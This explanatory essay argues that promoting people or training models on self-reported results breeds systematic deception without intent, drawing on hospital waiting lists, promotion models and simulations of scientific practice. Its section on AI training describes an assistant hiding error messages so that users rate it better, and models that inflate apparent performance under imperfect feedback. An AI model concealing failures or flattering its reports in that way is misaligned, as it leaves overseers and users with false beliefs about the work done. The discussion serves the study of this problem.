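# How selecting on reported results produces deception that nobody intends

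## What is deception without intent, and what is selection on reported outcomes?

Selection on reported outcomes means deciding whom to promote, fund or keep based on results that the candidates themselves report. If some candidates' reports are too favourable and nobody checks them, those candidates tend to win, and the people in charge come to believe that things are better than they are. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this because developers train AI models in a similar way, using the judgement of people who cannot check everything a model has done.

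In a hypothetical health service, twenty regional hospital managers each report the average wait for an operation to head office every quarter. Every few years, head office promotes the managers who reported the shortest waits. It audits almost no one. Head office cares about the true outcome, which is how long patients actually waited, but it sees only the reported outcome, which is the number on the form.

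Counting a wait takes judgement. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) describes legitimate reasons for a patient to leave a waiting list without treatment: staff may find that the patient's "clock" should never have started, or a routine check may show that the same case is listed twice. Two conscientious managers can therefore treat patients equally fast and still report different numbers, for example if one writes three times to a patient who has stopped replying before removing them from the list and the other writes only once. Outsiders also struggle to tell legitimate corrections from manipulation. According to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, The Times alleged that an 86,000 drop in the English lists came only from removing patients through such checks, and the government denied this.

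### Sorting people and tempting them

Suppose patients in all twenty regions really wait 14 weeks. Ten managers report 14. The other ten report 12 because of counting habits they picked up long before anyone mentioned promotion. Those two weeks are their reporting bias, which is the lasting amount by which someone's reports look better than the truth, whatever the cause. It doesn't include luck in a single quarter. Head office promotes the ten who report 12. The average bias is one week across all twenty managers and two weeks among those promoted, even though no manager changed their behaviour. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average behaviour that comes from keeping some members and dropping others.

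In another version of the story, all twenty managers count carefully and each report 14. Head office then announces its promotion rule. Ten managers see what it will reward, trim their lists and report 12, and head office promotes them. This is an incentive effect, because those managers foresaw a reward and acted to get it.

Head office's spreadsheet looks the same in both stories: ten regions at 14 weeks, ten at 12, and a promoted group whose figures are two weeks too good. To tell the stories apart, we need other data, such as what each manager reported before the rule existed, or what each one reports once promotion no longer depends on the figure. Under pure selection, the ten managers at 12 weeks were already reporting 12 before the rule and continue to do so after it ends. Under a pure incentive effect, they started at 14 and should drift back after the rule ends. Most real organisations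 probably have some of both.

Incentives do lead some people to deceive. *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (Insurance Journal, 2017) describes a workplace study in which middle managers, under pressure to reach performance numbers, knowingly had their staff produce those numbers by unethical means. Many employees objected, but most went along. Niki den Nieuwenboer of the University of Kansas, who worked on the study, faulted upper management for never checking that the behaviour behind the numbers was really happening. Economists who study promotion call the sorting side screening, and *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) examines how misreporting undermines it among Chinese mayors.

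Approval can also select among one person's habits, rather than among people. A manager who tries several ways of counting over the years, and keeps whichever ones please head office, may settle on the flattering one without ever checking whether it is accurate. This form of selection most resembles AI training.

### What counts as deception

The dictionary definition of deceiving, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out, it implies that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. The traditional definition narrows deceiving to intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers still accept that a person can deceive by mistake, but many do not, and they use "mislead" as the neutral word for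 causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

Computer scientists have turned the intent-based definition into something one can test from behaviour alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a version that Ward and other colleagues had worked out. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision,
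- the target believes the proposition, and it is false,
- the signaller does not believe it.

Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. A signaller intends its action to bring about an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had that outcome been certain anyway.

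Their example is a small war game. A player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and the enemy sees only whether the player defends or retreats. The player earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for choosing the action that suits their strength, which for a weak player is retreating. The enemy attacks only players who retreat, so a weak player earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, which makes them look strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak player would retreat and earn 3. The weak player therefore defends only to avoid an attack, which makes the bluff intentional.

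The same test works on a hospital manager: guarantee the promotion whatever the numbers say, and see whether the counting changes. The managers who trimmed their lists to win promotion go back to 14 weeks. They never believed the 12, so they deceived head office. The managers who had always counted loosely carry on reporting 12, because they think that is how one counts. Head office still holds a false belief, but on the intent-based definition nobody has deceived it. (The match with incentive and selection effects is not perfect. A manager who adopts the looser rule with promotion in mind, and then comes sincerely to believe the result, acts with the intention but without the disbelief.)

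*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement of intent. It defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. An AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. It need only show a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, where something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, explains the pattern.

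Biologists have long used the word "deception" without implying intent. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, a study of footballers who dive, says that in their usage deception occurs "when an individual benefits from signalling false information to a receiver". One daisy deceives in this sense because its spots look like female bee flies and attract males, which pollinate it. *Catch me if you can*, a study of wild mice, describes a scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell that runs from such mimicry to planned deceit. Gulls fall in between. They drum on the ground with their feet, which makes vibrations like those of a digging mole, and eat the worms that come to the surface. The gull has only associated drumming with food, so its behaviour counts as deceptive but not intentionally deceptive. The same can fairly be said of the manager who kept the counting habits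 that pleased head office.

The terms used to describe mimicry also apply well here. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes a mimic that fools a dupe by imitating a model, as when a harmless species looks like a poisonous one. In the health service, the model is a manager whose patients really wait only 12 weeks, the mimic is a manager whose patients only appear to, and the dupe is head office.

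The hospital case is plainly deception on Park and colleagues' definition where managers trimmed their lists to get promoted. Where promotion only selected among managers' existing habits, the answer depends on timing. Before any promotions, ten managers may count loosely out of habit, but no benefit explains why they have that habit. After several rounds, loose counters fill the senior posts because their figures looked good. Head office's error is now systematic, and reward explains it, which seems to be enough to meet the definition. It is less clear whether to call each manager deceptive or the promotion scheme. "Intent-free deception" is a reasonable name for the result, meaning that a source systematically causes false beliefs that benefit it, without aiming to cause them. Anyone who thinks deception requires intent can call it systematic misleading without changing the causal claim.

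Simple error isn't deception under either definition. A manager who once types 11 instead of 14 doesn't intend to mislead, and next quarter's slip is as likely to make the region look worse. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error from deception in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an error, even if the invention happens to impress a user. The paper calls a falsehood deception once it becomes more likely the more it is rewarded, recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers who study reef fish also have to distinguish mimicry from chance resemblance. The criteria in *Who Resembles Whom?* include evidence that the resemblance fools the target and benefits the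 supposed mimic, because a chance look-alike could just as easily live in the same place as the species it resembles.

### How AI training works

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. They determine the probability of each possible output for a given piece of text, and this mapping from text to probabilities is the model's policy. In one common kind of training, the model produces an output and an overseer, which may be a person or another program, judges it. The judgement is converted into a number, called the reward. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the reward. Over many repetitions, outputs that earned high rewards become more probable.

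In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and choose the one they judge better. Since people cannot read millions of outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward. The standard mathematics assumes that people choose the better output more reliably when the difference in quality is larger, but people can only compare what they see.

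*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or concealed a failed installation. If the user assumes the best, they prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one, and training on that preference makes hiding more likely. The true outcome here is the state of the computer, and the reported outcome is what appears on the screen. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, feedback based on what the user sees produces policies that inflate their apparent performance, sacrifice actual performance to look good, or both.

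Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explains in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team deliberately chose a "trial and error" notion of deception, which ignores what happens inside the agent. He and Filan discuss a robot that opens a refrigerator door, and its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. On its own, this is the owner's odd mistake. But if the mistake earns the robot a thumbs-up, training will find and reinforce the door-opening, and Emmons is then willing to call it deception.

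None of this requires the model to want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward instils habits in a model and will not become the main thing the model values for its own sake. Others expect powerful models to pursue reward itself, in which case training would also have an incentive effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats both outcomes as possible products of one process, which strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour. A developer cannot tell from good training scores which kind of model it has.

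### The argument in steps

1. Some sources, whether managers or a model's ways of answering, have a lasting reporting bias, and its size varies between them.
2. The evaluator rewards the reported outcome and rarely checks it against the true one.
3. Sources with a larger bias are not so much worse at the real work that their reports come out no better than anyone else's.
4. Reward decides what stays or grows. Head office promotes the managers with the best reports, and gradient descent makes highly rated outputs more probable.
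5. It follows that what the evaluator ends up with is, on average, more biased than what it started with, and its beliefs are too favourable in a systematic way.
6. None of these steps mentions an aim to mislead, so the result can arise without one.
7. Training a model under an imperfect overseer meets the same conditions.

The argument could fail in several ways. If the gaps between reports and truth are all luck, the promoted managers' figures should return to the true values the following year, leaving no lasting bias. Frequent audits would make the second premise false. If managers who count carefully also run much better hospitals, they may be promoted on their reported figures anyway. The argument shows only that deception doesn't require intent, not that intent was absent in a real hospital or model. It also describes only one round of selection. When those selected train their successors,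 the bias may spread further, as Smaldino and McElreath have argued about research methods.

The best-known ancestor of this argument is Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s. He held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more corruption pressure the indicator comes under, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which he thought lose their value as a measure once scores become the goal of teaching. Campbell's wording leaves open whether people respond to the measure or are selected by it, though "pressure" and "goal" suggest the first, and most readers have taken the law that way. The law would cover teachers who start drilling for the test. It would also cover a school system in which every teacher carries on as before, while the authorities keep only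 those whose habits happen to produce high scores.

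## How does one round of promotion favour people whose reports are too good?

In the hospital example, all twenty regions were equally good and luck played no part, so promotion picked out exactly the managers who counted loosely. Real managers also differ in ability and luck, so an excellent report is much weaker evidence of flattering reporting habits. A small statistical model shows how much of the effect remains.

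### Splitting a report into its parts

Suppose head office scores each region by how many weeks shorter than the national average its wait appears to be, so that higher is better. Write a manager's report as

R = q + b + e

where

- q is quality, the number of weeks by which the region's patients really beat the average in a normal year,
- b is reporting bias, the number of weeks that the manager's way of counting adds to the score,
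- e is luck, such as a mild winter or a typing slip, which starts afresh every year.

We assume that the three are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero. A mean bias of zero doesn't imply that managers are accurate on average. If they all reported waits two weeks shorter than the true ones, head office would underestimate national waits, but no manager would gain an advantage over another, because only differences in bias affect who wins.

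How much bias should we expect behind a report of r? Since b is unrelated to q and e, the only reason it moves together with R is that it is a part of R, and its covariance with R is therefore just its own variance. For normal variables, the expected bias then follows a straight line:

E[b | R = r] = r × var(b) / var(R)

Here var(R) is the sum of the variances of q, b and e. Replacing var(b) in the numerator with var(q) or var(e) gives the expected quality or luck instead. So, on average, the amount by which a report exceeds the mean divides into quality, bias and luck in proportion to how much each varies among the candidates.

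Suppose the standard deviations are 1 week for quality, half a week for bias and 1 week for luck. The variances are 1, 0.25 and 1, which sum to 2.25, so reports have a standard deviation of 1.5 weeks. Head office promotes the top 10%. The top tenth of any normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the promoted managers' mean report is about 2.63 weeks. Quality and luck each account for four ninths of that, and bias for one ninth. About 73% of the promoted managers have an above-average bias, compared with half of all candidates.

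So promotion does find better managers here. It finds more flattering counters at the same time. The balance changes if the candidates are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.3:

| Average among the promoted 10%, in weeks | Quality varies by 1 | Quality varies by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report this year | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| Quality | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Luck | 1.17 | 1.52 |
| Bias | 0.29 | 0.38 |
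| Expected report next year | 1.46 | 0.52 |

Among near-equals, the promoted managers exceed the pool average by more in bias than in quality. The ratio of the bias gain to the quality gain is always var(b) to var(q), which is 1 to 4 in the first pool and nearly 3 to 1 in the second. This ratio doesn't depend on luck or on how strict the promotion is. If head office promoted only the top 1% of the first pool, those managers would average 1.78 weeks of quality and 0.44 weeks of bias, so they would be better at the job but also flatter their figures more.

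Pools of near-equals are probably common. A profession that admits people through a hard exam has already removed much of the variation in quality, and the exam does nothing about their counting habits. (Repeated promotion on the same kind of report doesn't have this effect in the model. It narrows the differences in quality, but the gains stay at 1 to 4 however many rounds there are, because the reports never separate q from b.)

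In the model, bias and quality are unrelated across all candidates. But among the promoted tenth of the first pool, a manager with one more week of bias has on average about 0.4 weeks less quality, because managers whose generous counting helped them qualify needed less of everything else, including quality.

### Why next year's figures don't give the bias away

The year after promotion, the managers' luck averages zero again. Their mean report falls from 2.63 to 1.46 even if they work as before. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme result to do less well the next time.

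Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, explains an old joke about management, that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Lazear treats measured ability as the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part. Among people who meet a promotion standard, the temporary part is positive on average. Afterwards it averages zero, so they seem to get worse. If a firm promoted everyone who tossed three heads in a row and then asked them to do it again, on average seven out of eight would fail.

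A sensible firm allows for this by requiring a higher measured ability for promotion. In one of Lazear's examples, a worker belongs in the harder job if their ability is above 2. When luck varies as much as lasting ability does, the firm should require a measured ability of 4.01, because about half of what it measures is luck. The decline after promotion still happens, but in Lazear's view it doesn't mean the firm has made a mistake.

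Lazear's model has no lasting bias, and adding one changes what the firm can learn. By comparing everyone's reports over two years, head office can work out how much of the variation is luck and correctly predict that the promoted group's reported lead will fall to 1.46 weeks. This success may well persuade head office that it has judged its managers accurately, but their patients are only 1.17 weeks ahead. The other 0.29 weeks is lasting bias, which head office can't distinguish from quality because both recur in the reports every year.

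A longer track record doesn't help with this either. Lazear finds that firms should observe people for longer before promoting them when luck matters more, and doing so does reduce the effect of luck. But if head office averaged enough years of reports to remove luck entirely, the gains in quality and bias would grow by the same proportion, to 1.57 weeks and 0.39 weeks for the top 10% of the first pool.

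### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a closely related effect, the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with no bias towards guessing too high or too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average they get less than they expected, because an option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate was too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* repeats a standard illustration in which every option is really worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty is about 2.

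The curse is also worst when the options are nearly equal. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the expected disappointment for three options. It is 0.85 when their true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. (The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.) When one option is clearly the best, it wins on its merits and luck makes little difference.

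People are disappointed by an option they chose only if they find out what it was worth, as a company does when it builds a factory. Head office only gets another report from the same manager, so it is disappointed when the manager's luck doesn't repeat but never learns about the bias.

The usual remedy for the curse is to treat high estimates with some scepticism. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who published a paper on the problem a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Roughly, this means estimating how much the true values vary across the group, then pulling each estimate towards the group's average by an amount that depends on that variation.

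In the first hospital pool, the right correction is to multiply every report by four ninths. Head office would then correctly credit the promoted managers with 1.17 weeks of quality. But multiplying every report by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the same managers are promoted, with the same 0.29 weeks of bias. Suppose one manager has a quality of 1.2 and no bias, another has a quality of 1 and a bias of 0.5, and luck affects neither report. They report 1.2 and 1.5. After the correction, head office credits them with 0.53 and 0.67, and it promotes the worse manager.

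Head office may lack the information needed for even this much accuracy. From reports alone, it can separate luck from everything that lasts, including bias, so it would multiply by five ninths and get 1.46 again. To get to four ninths, it has to know how much bias varies, which requires comparing at least some reports with the truth.

Discounting can change the ranking when head office knows that some reports are less reliable than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are very unreliable, and the highest is 60. Anyone who allows for the unreliable labels will take the box marked 50. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker study the general problem of picking the best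 members of a group from noisy scores of unequal precision. A hospital head office could use such methods if it knew which regions had erratic figures, for example because they treat few patients. The methods wouldn't correct for a region that steadily counts generously, because that habit doesn't make its figures erratic.

### Managers who sincerely underestimate risk

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor proposed another way for sincere error to win promotion. In their model, managers compete to become chief executive, and the board judges them by how their projects turn out because it cannot observe ability directly. Managers dislike risk but choose how much to take. An overconfident manager honestly believes that a project is safer than it is, and so takes more risk than an equally able rational colleague. Risky projects produce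 more large successes and more large failures, and the board chooses its next chief executive from the managers who had those successes.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the candidates are rational and half are overconfident. Both groups have the same average result, but the standard deviation is 1 for the rational candidates and 1.5 for the overconfident ones. If the board promotes the top 10%, about 72% of those promoted will be overconfident. If it promotes the top half, both groups do equally well, so the overconfident group's advantage depends on the board promoting few candidates.

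These managers don't have a positive b in the earlier formula, because their projects really did make the money. But their account of the risk is too favourable, and a board that doesn't know how much risk they took will overestimate their ability from their results. They are like the coin boxes with unreliable labels, and a board that applies the same discount to everyone will overrate them. They would also pass the test of intent from the hospital example, since they believe what they tell the board.

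Goel and Thakor don't regard this as simply a failure by the board. A risk-averse chief executive may turn down projects that shareholders would want, and a moderate tendency to underestimate risk offsets that. Only moderate overconfidence helps, though, and in the model boards dismiss chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid. This limits how much bias selection can favour, at least where the board can recognise extreme overconfidence.

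Overconfidence can also make people lose the contest. In *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?* (Santos-Pinto, 2022), workers choose how much effort to make, rather than how much risk to take. Two equally able workers compete, and whoever produces more wins. One sees their own productivity accurately. The other believes each unit of effort yields λ units of output, when it really yields one, so they are overconfident if λ is above 1. Each works until they think a little more effort would no longer raise their chance of winning enough to be worth it.

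If λ is only slightly above 1, effort looks unusually worthwhile to the overconfident worker, who works harder. The rival knows this and eases off a little, so the overconfident worker wins more than half the time. If λ is above a certain threshold, the overconfident worker is so sure of winning that more effort seems pointless. Both workers then do less than two unbiased workers would. The overconfident worker does the least, and so wins less than half the time while still expecting to win. Santos-Pinto also considers a worker who imagines having a fixed head start, unrelated to how productive their effort is. That kind of overconfidence lowers the chance of winning whatever its size.

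Later work supports the idea that middling confidence does best. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) let both competitors be biased and find that a player with middling confidence tends to beat the rival, while one with low or very high confidence tends to lose. This still holds if the two differ in ability, as long as the gap isn't too large.

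In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) question the first step in Goel and Thakor's argument, that overconfident people take more risk. In their model, players choose risk first and then effort. Two rational players both choose high risk, because effort then affects the result less and both can work less hard. Two very overconfident players both choose low risk, because each believes they are the stronger one and so wants luck to matter as little as possible.

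The disagreement is partly about what "overconfident" means. In Goel and Thakor's model it means underestimating risk, while Santos-Pinto and both sets of co-authors use it to mean overestimating one's own ability. Each account could be right about different people, and calling a candidate overconfident doesn't tell us whether they are likely to win.

A more important difference for false reports is that, in the models where overconfidence reduces effort, the employer sees what each worker actually produced, so an inflated self-image never raises the figures. Real candidates often describe their own work, so someone who overrates themselves may produce less and still report more. Whether they get promoted depends on which effect is larger.

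### When the effect disappears

That comparison has a simple form if we drop the assumption that quality and bias are independent. The expected bias behind a report becomes

E[b | R = r] = r × (var(b) + cov(q, b)) / var(R)

where cov(q, b) is the covariance of quality and bias, which is negative if people with a larger bias tend to be worse at the job. The effect vanishes when the covariance exactly cancels the variance of bias. This happens if every extra week of bias goes with a full week less of quality, so that flattering counters end up with reports no better than anyone else's. The very overconfident workers in Santos-Pinto's model might be like this if they also reported their own results. If each week of bias costs only half a week of quality, about half of the effect survives, and the promoted managers in the first pool have an average bias of 0.16 weeks instead of 0.29. If it costs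 more than a week, promotion favours people who undersell themselves. The relationship could also run the other way. Where the most able candidates are also the most inclined to flatter their figures, promotion raises bias by more than the simple formula implies.

The effect also vanishes if everyone has the same bias, because var(b) is then zero. A shared bias may still badly mislead head office about how long patients are waiting, but there are no differences in bias for promotion to select.

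In the last case, head office can easily check the true waits, so it can rank managers by q + e, and a flattering habit gives no advantage. Even imperfect checks can make a large difference. An audit that removed half of every manager's bias would cut the average bias among promoted managers from 0.29 weeks to about 0.08, because the effect depends on the variance of bias, and halving everyone's bias divides that variance by four.

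## What happens when the people promoted pass on their methods?

A round of promotion changes who holds the senior posts without changing how everyone else counts. But senior managers train junior ones, and ambitious juniors copy those who were promoted. Over several rounds, the promoted managers' counting habits can spread through the whole service.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, took Darwin's three conditions for natural selection and applied them to the working habits of scientists. They apply to hospital managers too:

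1. Variation: managers count waits in different ways.
2. Consequences for success: a manager's way of counting affects whether they get promoted, and so how many others learn from them.
3. Inheritance: trainees pick up habits from their teachers, or imitate successful people they have never met.

If new managers all learned to count from a national manual and stuck to it, the third condition would not be met. Promotion would still favour managers who count loosely, but new managers wouldn't learn their methods, so those methods would disappear when they retired.

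### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory late in life, published an equation in 1970 that keeps account of such changes. Let b be a manager's reporting bias and w the number of managers in the next generation who learned from them. Then

change in average b = cov(w, b) / w̄ + E[w × d] / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of successors per manager, E means the average over all managers in the old generation, and d is the average bias of a manager's successors minus the manager's own bias. The equation follows from counting each old manager once for every successor, which gives a new average bias of E[w × (b + d)] / w̄. Subtracting the old average leaves the two terms above.

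The first term, the selection effect, is positive when managers with a larger bias have more successors. The second term covers any change in the bias between teacher and pupil. Trainees may forget what they were taught, or a good training course may correct it. They may also see what head office rewards and shade their figures further than anyone taught them to.

In the simplest hospital example, ten managers had a bias of two weeks and ten had none. Suppose each of the first ten trains two successors and the others train nobody. The average number of successors is 1 and the covariance is 1, so the first term adds one week. If the trainees copy their teachers exactly, average bias rises from one week to two. If each trainee's bias is half a week smaller than their teacher's, the second term is minus half a week, and the average rises only to 1.5 weeks.

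The equation is true by definition, so it can't tell us why w and b go together. For that we need a model of promotion, such as the one-round model with normal distributions, in which the promoted tenth had an average bias 0.29 weeks above the pool's. Suppose that only promoted managers train successors, and that trainees take on a share h of whatever sets their teacher apart from the current average. Otherwise they count like everyone around them. The second term then cancels all but a share h of the first:

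change in average b = h × 0.29 weeks

If h is one half and new quirks keep managers as varied as before, average bias rises by about 0.15 weeks per round, or about 1.5 weeks over ten rounds. This lowers the reported national wait by the same amount, but no patient is treated sooner as a result.

Quality can spread the same way, and in that pool promotion selected for it four times as strongly as for bias. But a way of filling in a form is probably easier to learn than the ability to run a hospital. If trainees inherit half of their teacher's distinctive bias but only a tenth of the teacher's distinctive quality, bias gains 0.15 weeks per round and quality gains 0.12.

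The rise in average bias also depends on where trainees get the rest of their habits. If they get them from an accurate manual instead of from colleagues, each round of training moves everyone's bias part of the way back to zero. Average bias then levels off at 0.29 weeks if h is 0.5 and at about 1.2 weeks if h is 0.8.

### Why last round's correction is too small

Suppose head office audits a random sample of regions each round, which is enough to estimate the average bias but not each manager's. It then subtracts that average from the next round's reports. By then, the average bias has grown by 0.15 weeks (if trainees learn the rest from colleagues), so the corrected national figure is always slightly too good. If head office audits only once, at the start, and keeps using the same correction, the error grows to 1.5 weeks by the tenth round.

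A more careful head office could notice the trend over several audits and add 0.15 weeks in advance. It would then be right on average, at least until the training or the promotion rate changed. But this correction, like discounting every report for luck, wouldn't change the ranking, so the bias would keep growing.

### A simulation of honest laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath studied this process in a computer simulation of 100 competing laboratories. They assumed that the scientists never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Three numbers describe each laboratory:

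- power, W, the probability that it recognises a true hypothesis as true,
- effort, e, from 1 to 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods,
- its replication rate, the share of its studies that repeat published work.

At each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so careful laboratories do fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true. The laboratory's false positive rate, the probability that it accepts a false hypothesis, is

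α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

All laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. A new finding earns 1 point.

After each time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods. Each inherited number that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of changing slightly, up or down. Smaldino and McElreath ran this for a million steps and averaged 50 runs for each setting.

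They first let power evolve while holding effort fixed. Power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so laboratories declared every hypothesis true. Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic, since no one could get away with it. In the more important runs they held power at 0.8, as an institution might by enforcing standards it can measure, and let effort evolve. Effort collapsed. Their formulas show how much a laboratory gains by this over 100 time steps, which is roughly its lifetime:

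| Over 100 time steps | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies of new hypotheses | 63 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 3 | 60 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much. It also publishes more true findings, because it has time for more studies, but readers can't tell which eight of its 68 papers are true. In the hospital example's terms, the true outcome is what a laboratory has really discovered, the reported outcome is its list of publications, and the reporting bias is its false findings.

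### Why replication doesn't stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's work, under rules that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned half a point. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. The replication rate started at 1% of studies and could evolve, but effort still collapsed.

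The original paper reported that replication rose slowly to about 8% in these runs, but this came from a programming error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues found the error when they rebuilt the simulation from its written description for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). The program had always used the initial replication rate instead of each laboratory's own. With the error fixed, replication rises to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls, while the false positive rate still ends at 67%. The other main results held up.

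The corrected version makes the reason for the decline clearer. At first, a careful study of a new hypothesis gives a publishable result only one time in eight, so the guaranteed half point for a replication is worth more. But because journals publish replications whatever they find, effort only slows them down, and selection favours careless replications. Without the penalties, new work would be worth more once over half of it came out positive, which happens when effort falls below about 4.

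When Smaldino and McElreath fixed the replication rate at 25% or 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. To see why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the laboratories had an effort of 75 and half had 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average because the others incurred the penalty more often. But some careless laboratories avoided it by luck, and these had the highest scores. Since the best of ten founds the next laboratory, the highest scores matter more than the average. Goel and Thakor's overconfident managers win promotion for much the same reason.

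This doesn't imply that every penalty must fail. Smaldino and McElreath think their result is robust as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output, but they did not test the full range of parameter values. Calling the scientists honest is also an interpretation, because the program doesn't represent motives. The same code would describe a field founded by a few cynics whose students sincerely copied them.

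### Fifty years of low statistical power

For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Low power is usually caused by small samples. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about low power in 1962, and many others have done so since.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" combined 25 reviews from two earlier surveys with 19 newly found ones. The 44 reviews date from 1960 to 2011 and cover published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Power showed essentially no trend over time, with year explaining about 0.1% of the variation between reviews (R² = 0.00097).

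Selection could explain why decades of advice had so little effect. Small studies are cheap, and a laboratory that runs many of them will get some positive results to publish. In a footnote to the preprint of the same paper, Smaldino and McElreath add that a field's statistical power might rise for a while and then fall again. If researchers' hypotheses don't improve, larger studies will mostly produce more convincing negative results, which are hard to publish.

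But a flat line is weak evidence for this explanation. Researchers might instead choose small samples strategically in response to incentives, misunderstand statistics, or lack the money for larger samples. The reviews don't show whether laboratories with low power placed more students in good jobs, or whether those students kept their supervisors' methods, so they don't test the second and third of Darwin's conditions. The simulation also predicts that methods will decline from a careful start. A flat line fits that prediction only if methods had already reached their lowest point by 1960 or something else was keeping them steady.

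There is some evidence on the separate conditions. French evolutionary biologists hired by the national research agency in 2013 averaged 22 publications, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005, so output seems to matter for getting a job. Smaldino and McElreath also cite work by Vankov and colleagues on psychologists' misunderstandings of statistics, which tend to make positive results more likely. Misunderstandings that would damage a career are much rarer. Random ignorance wouldn't produce this pattern. Selection would, but so would wishful thinking. Smaldino and McElreath think the mechanism is probably a mix of strategy and selection, but say there isn't enough evidence to tell.

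### Later models with different assumptions

In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020; journal version 2021) changed the assumption that every laboratory draws its hypotheses from the same pool. In their model, laboratories also put effort into theory, and those that work harder choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful work then helps a laboratory publish more.

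Effort collapsed as before when all hypotheses had a 1% chance of being true, and it also collapsed when they all had a 25% chance. But when effort could raise the chance from 1% towards 25%, laboratories evolved high effort and few false positives. Good hypotheses therefore protected the field only when laboratories had to work for them.

If a laboratory in the careful state cuts its effort a little, it starts testing worse hypotheses. It is still strict enough to reject most of the false ones, so it publishes less. The covariance between sloppiness and success in the Price equation is now negative, as it can be in the one-round model when people who report flattering results are much worse at the real work.

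The careless state is also stable. A laboratory that accepts every hypothesis gains nothing by choosing better ones, so a field that starts out careless remains so. Replication alone can't move it out of that state, although it can make the careful state easier to reach in a field with good theory. The reassuring result also holds only if careful methods can achieve a low false positive rate and theory separates good hypotheses from bad.

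In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) modelled a system in which journals could publish negative results, reviewers could block mistaken findings, and laboratories needed grants to run studies. For simplicity, they also dropped the assumption that careful work takes longer. Publishing negative results helped only when they counted for nearly as much as positive ones, and peer review helped only when it was almost perfect. Giving out grants at random slowed the decline but did not change the final outcome.

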